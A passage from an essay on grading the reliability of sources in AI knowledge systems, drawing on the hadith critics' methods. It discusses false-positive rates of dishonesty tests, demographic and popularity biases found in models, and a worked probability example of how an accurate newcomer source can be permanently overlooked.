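Many of the men in the critics' dictionaries were dead before anyone read about them, but a living reporter or pharmacist who receives a low grade can lose readers and work. Raja warns that when people contribute to a knowledge base, the registry becomes a system for rating them, possibly at their own workplace. He calls for open criteria and grades that people can contest, but does not explain how this would work.

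Even an accurate test for dishonesty can flag many honest authors. Suppose 2% of 10,000 authors are dishonest, and an automatic test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of the honest ones. It flags 180 dishonest authors and 294 honest ones, so 62% of the flagged authors are honest. A person should therefore review each case before the system lowers a grade for dishonesty. The author should see the evidence, have a chance to answer it, and be able to recover from old mistakes. The hadith critics' preference for criticism with a stated reason is useful here because it gives the author something specific to dispute.

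Irrelevant traits can also affect grades. Schuster and colleagues found that when two people made conflicting claims, most of the 13 models they tested slightly favored women, older people and people with academic titles. The effects were weak, but a system that lets its model decide how much weight to give each source may apply these biases to real authors. Tracing answers to training data could also be unfair to writers. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may identify the wrong documents, which could lead to unwarranted blame or payments to the wrong people.

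### Accurate outsiders

A system that favors established sources may ignore an outsider who is right. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested favored popular sources, so the problem can arise even if the designer assigns no grades.

Suppose an established outlet is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an unknown blogger is right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 6.8% of questions:

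- only the blogger is right on 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%;
- only the outlet is right on 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%.

When the blogger and the outlet disagree, the blogger is right 72% of the time. But a system that has no record of the blogger and assumes the blogger is 80% accurate will put the blogger's chance of being right at 17% and follow the outlet every time.

This is a sensible choice given what the system knows, since few unknown bloggers are so accurate. The mistake becomes permanent if the system stops retrieving the blog, because it then never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. The hadith critics' exception for lone reports is little help, because it applied only to narrators with a long, well-supported record, which a newcomer can't have.

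A system can do better by reserving a small share of its audits for unknown sources, chosen at random so that nobody can buy a place. It should give priority to claims that can soon be checked against events. After about a hundred such checks, the blogger's record would be clear. Until then, the system can follow the outlet and still tell the reader that the blogger disagrees, especially if the blogger is warning of a danger.
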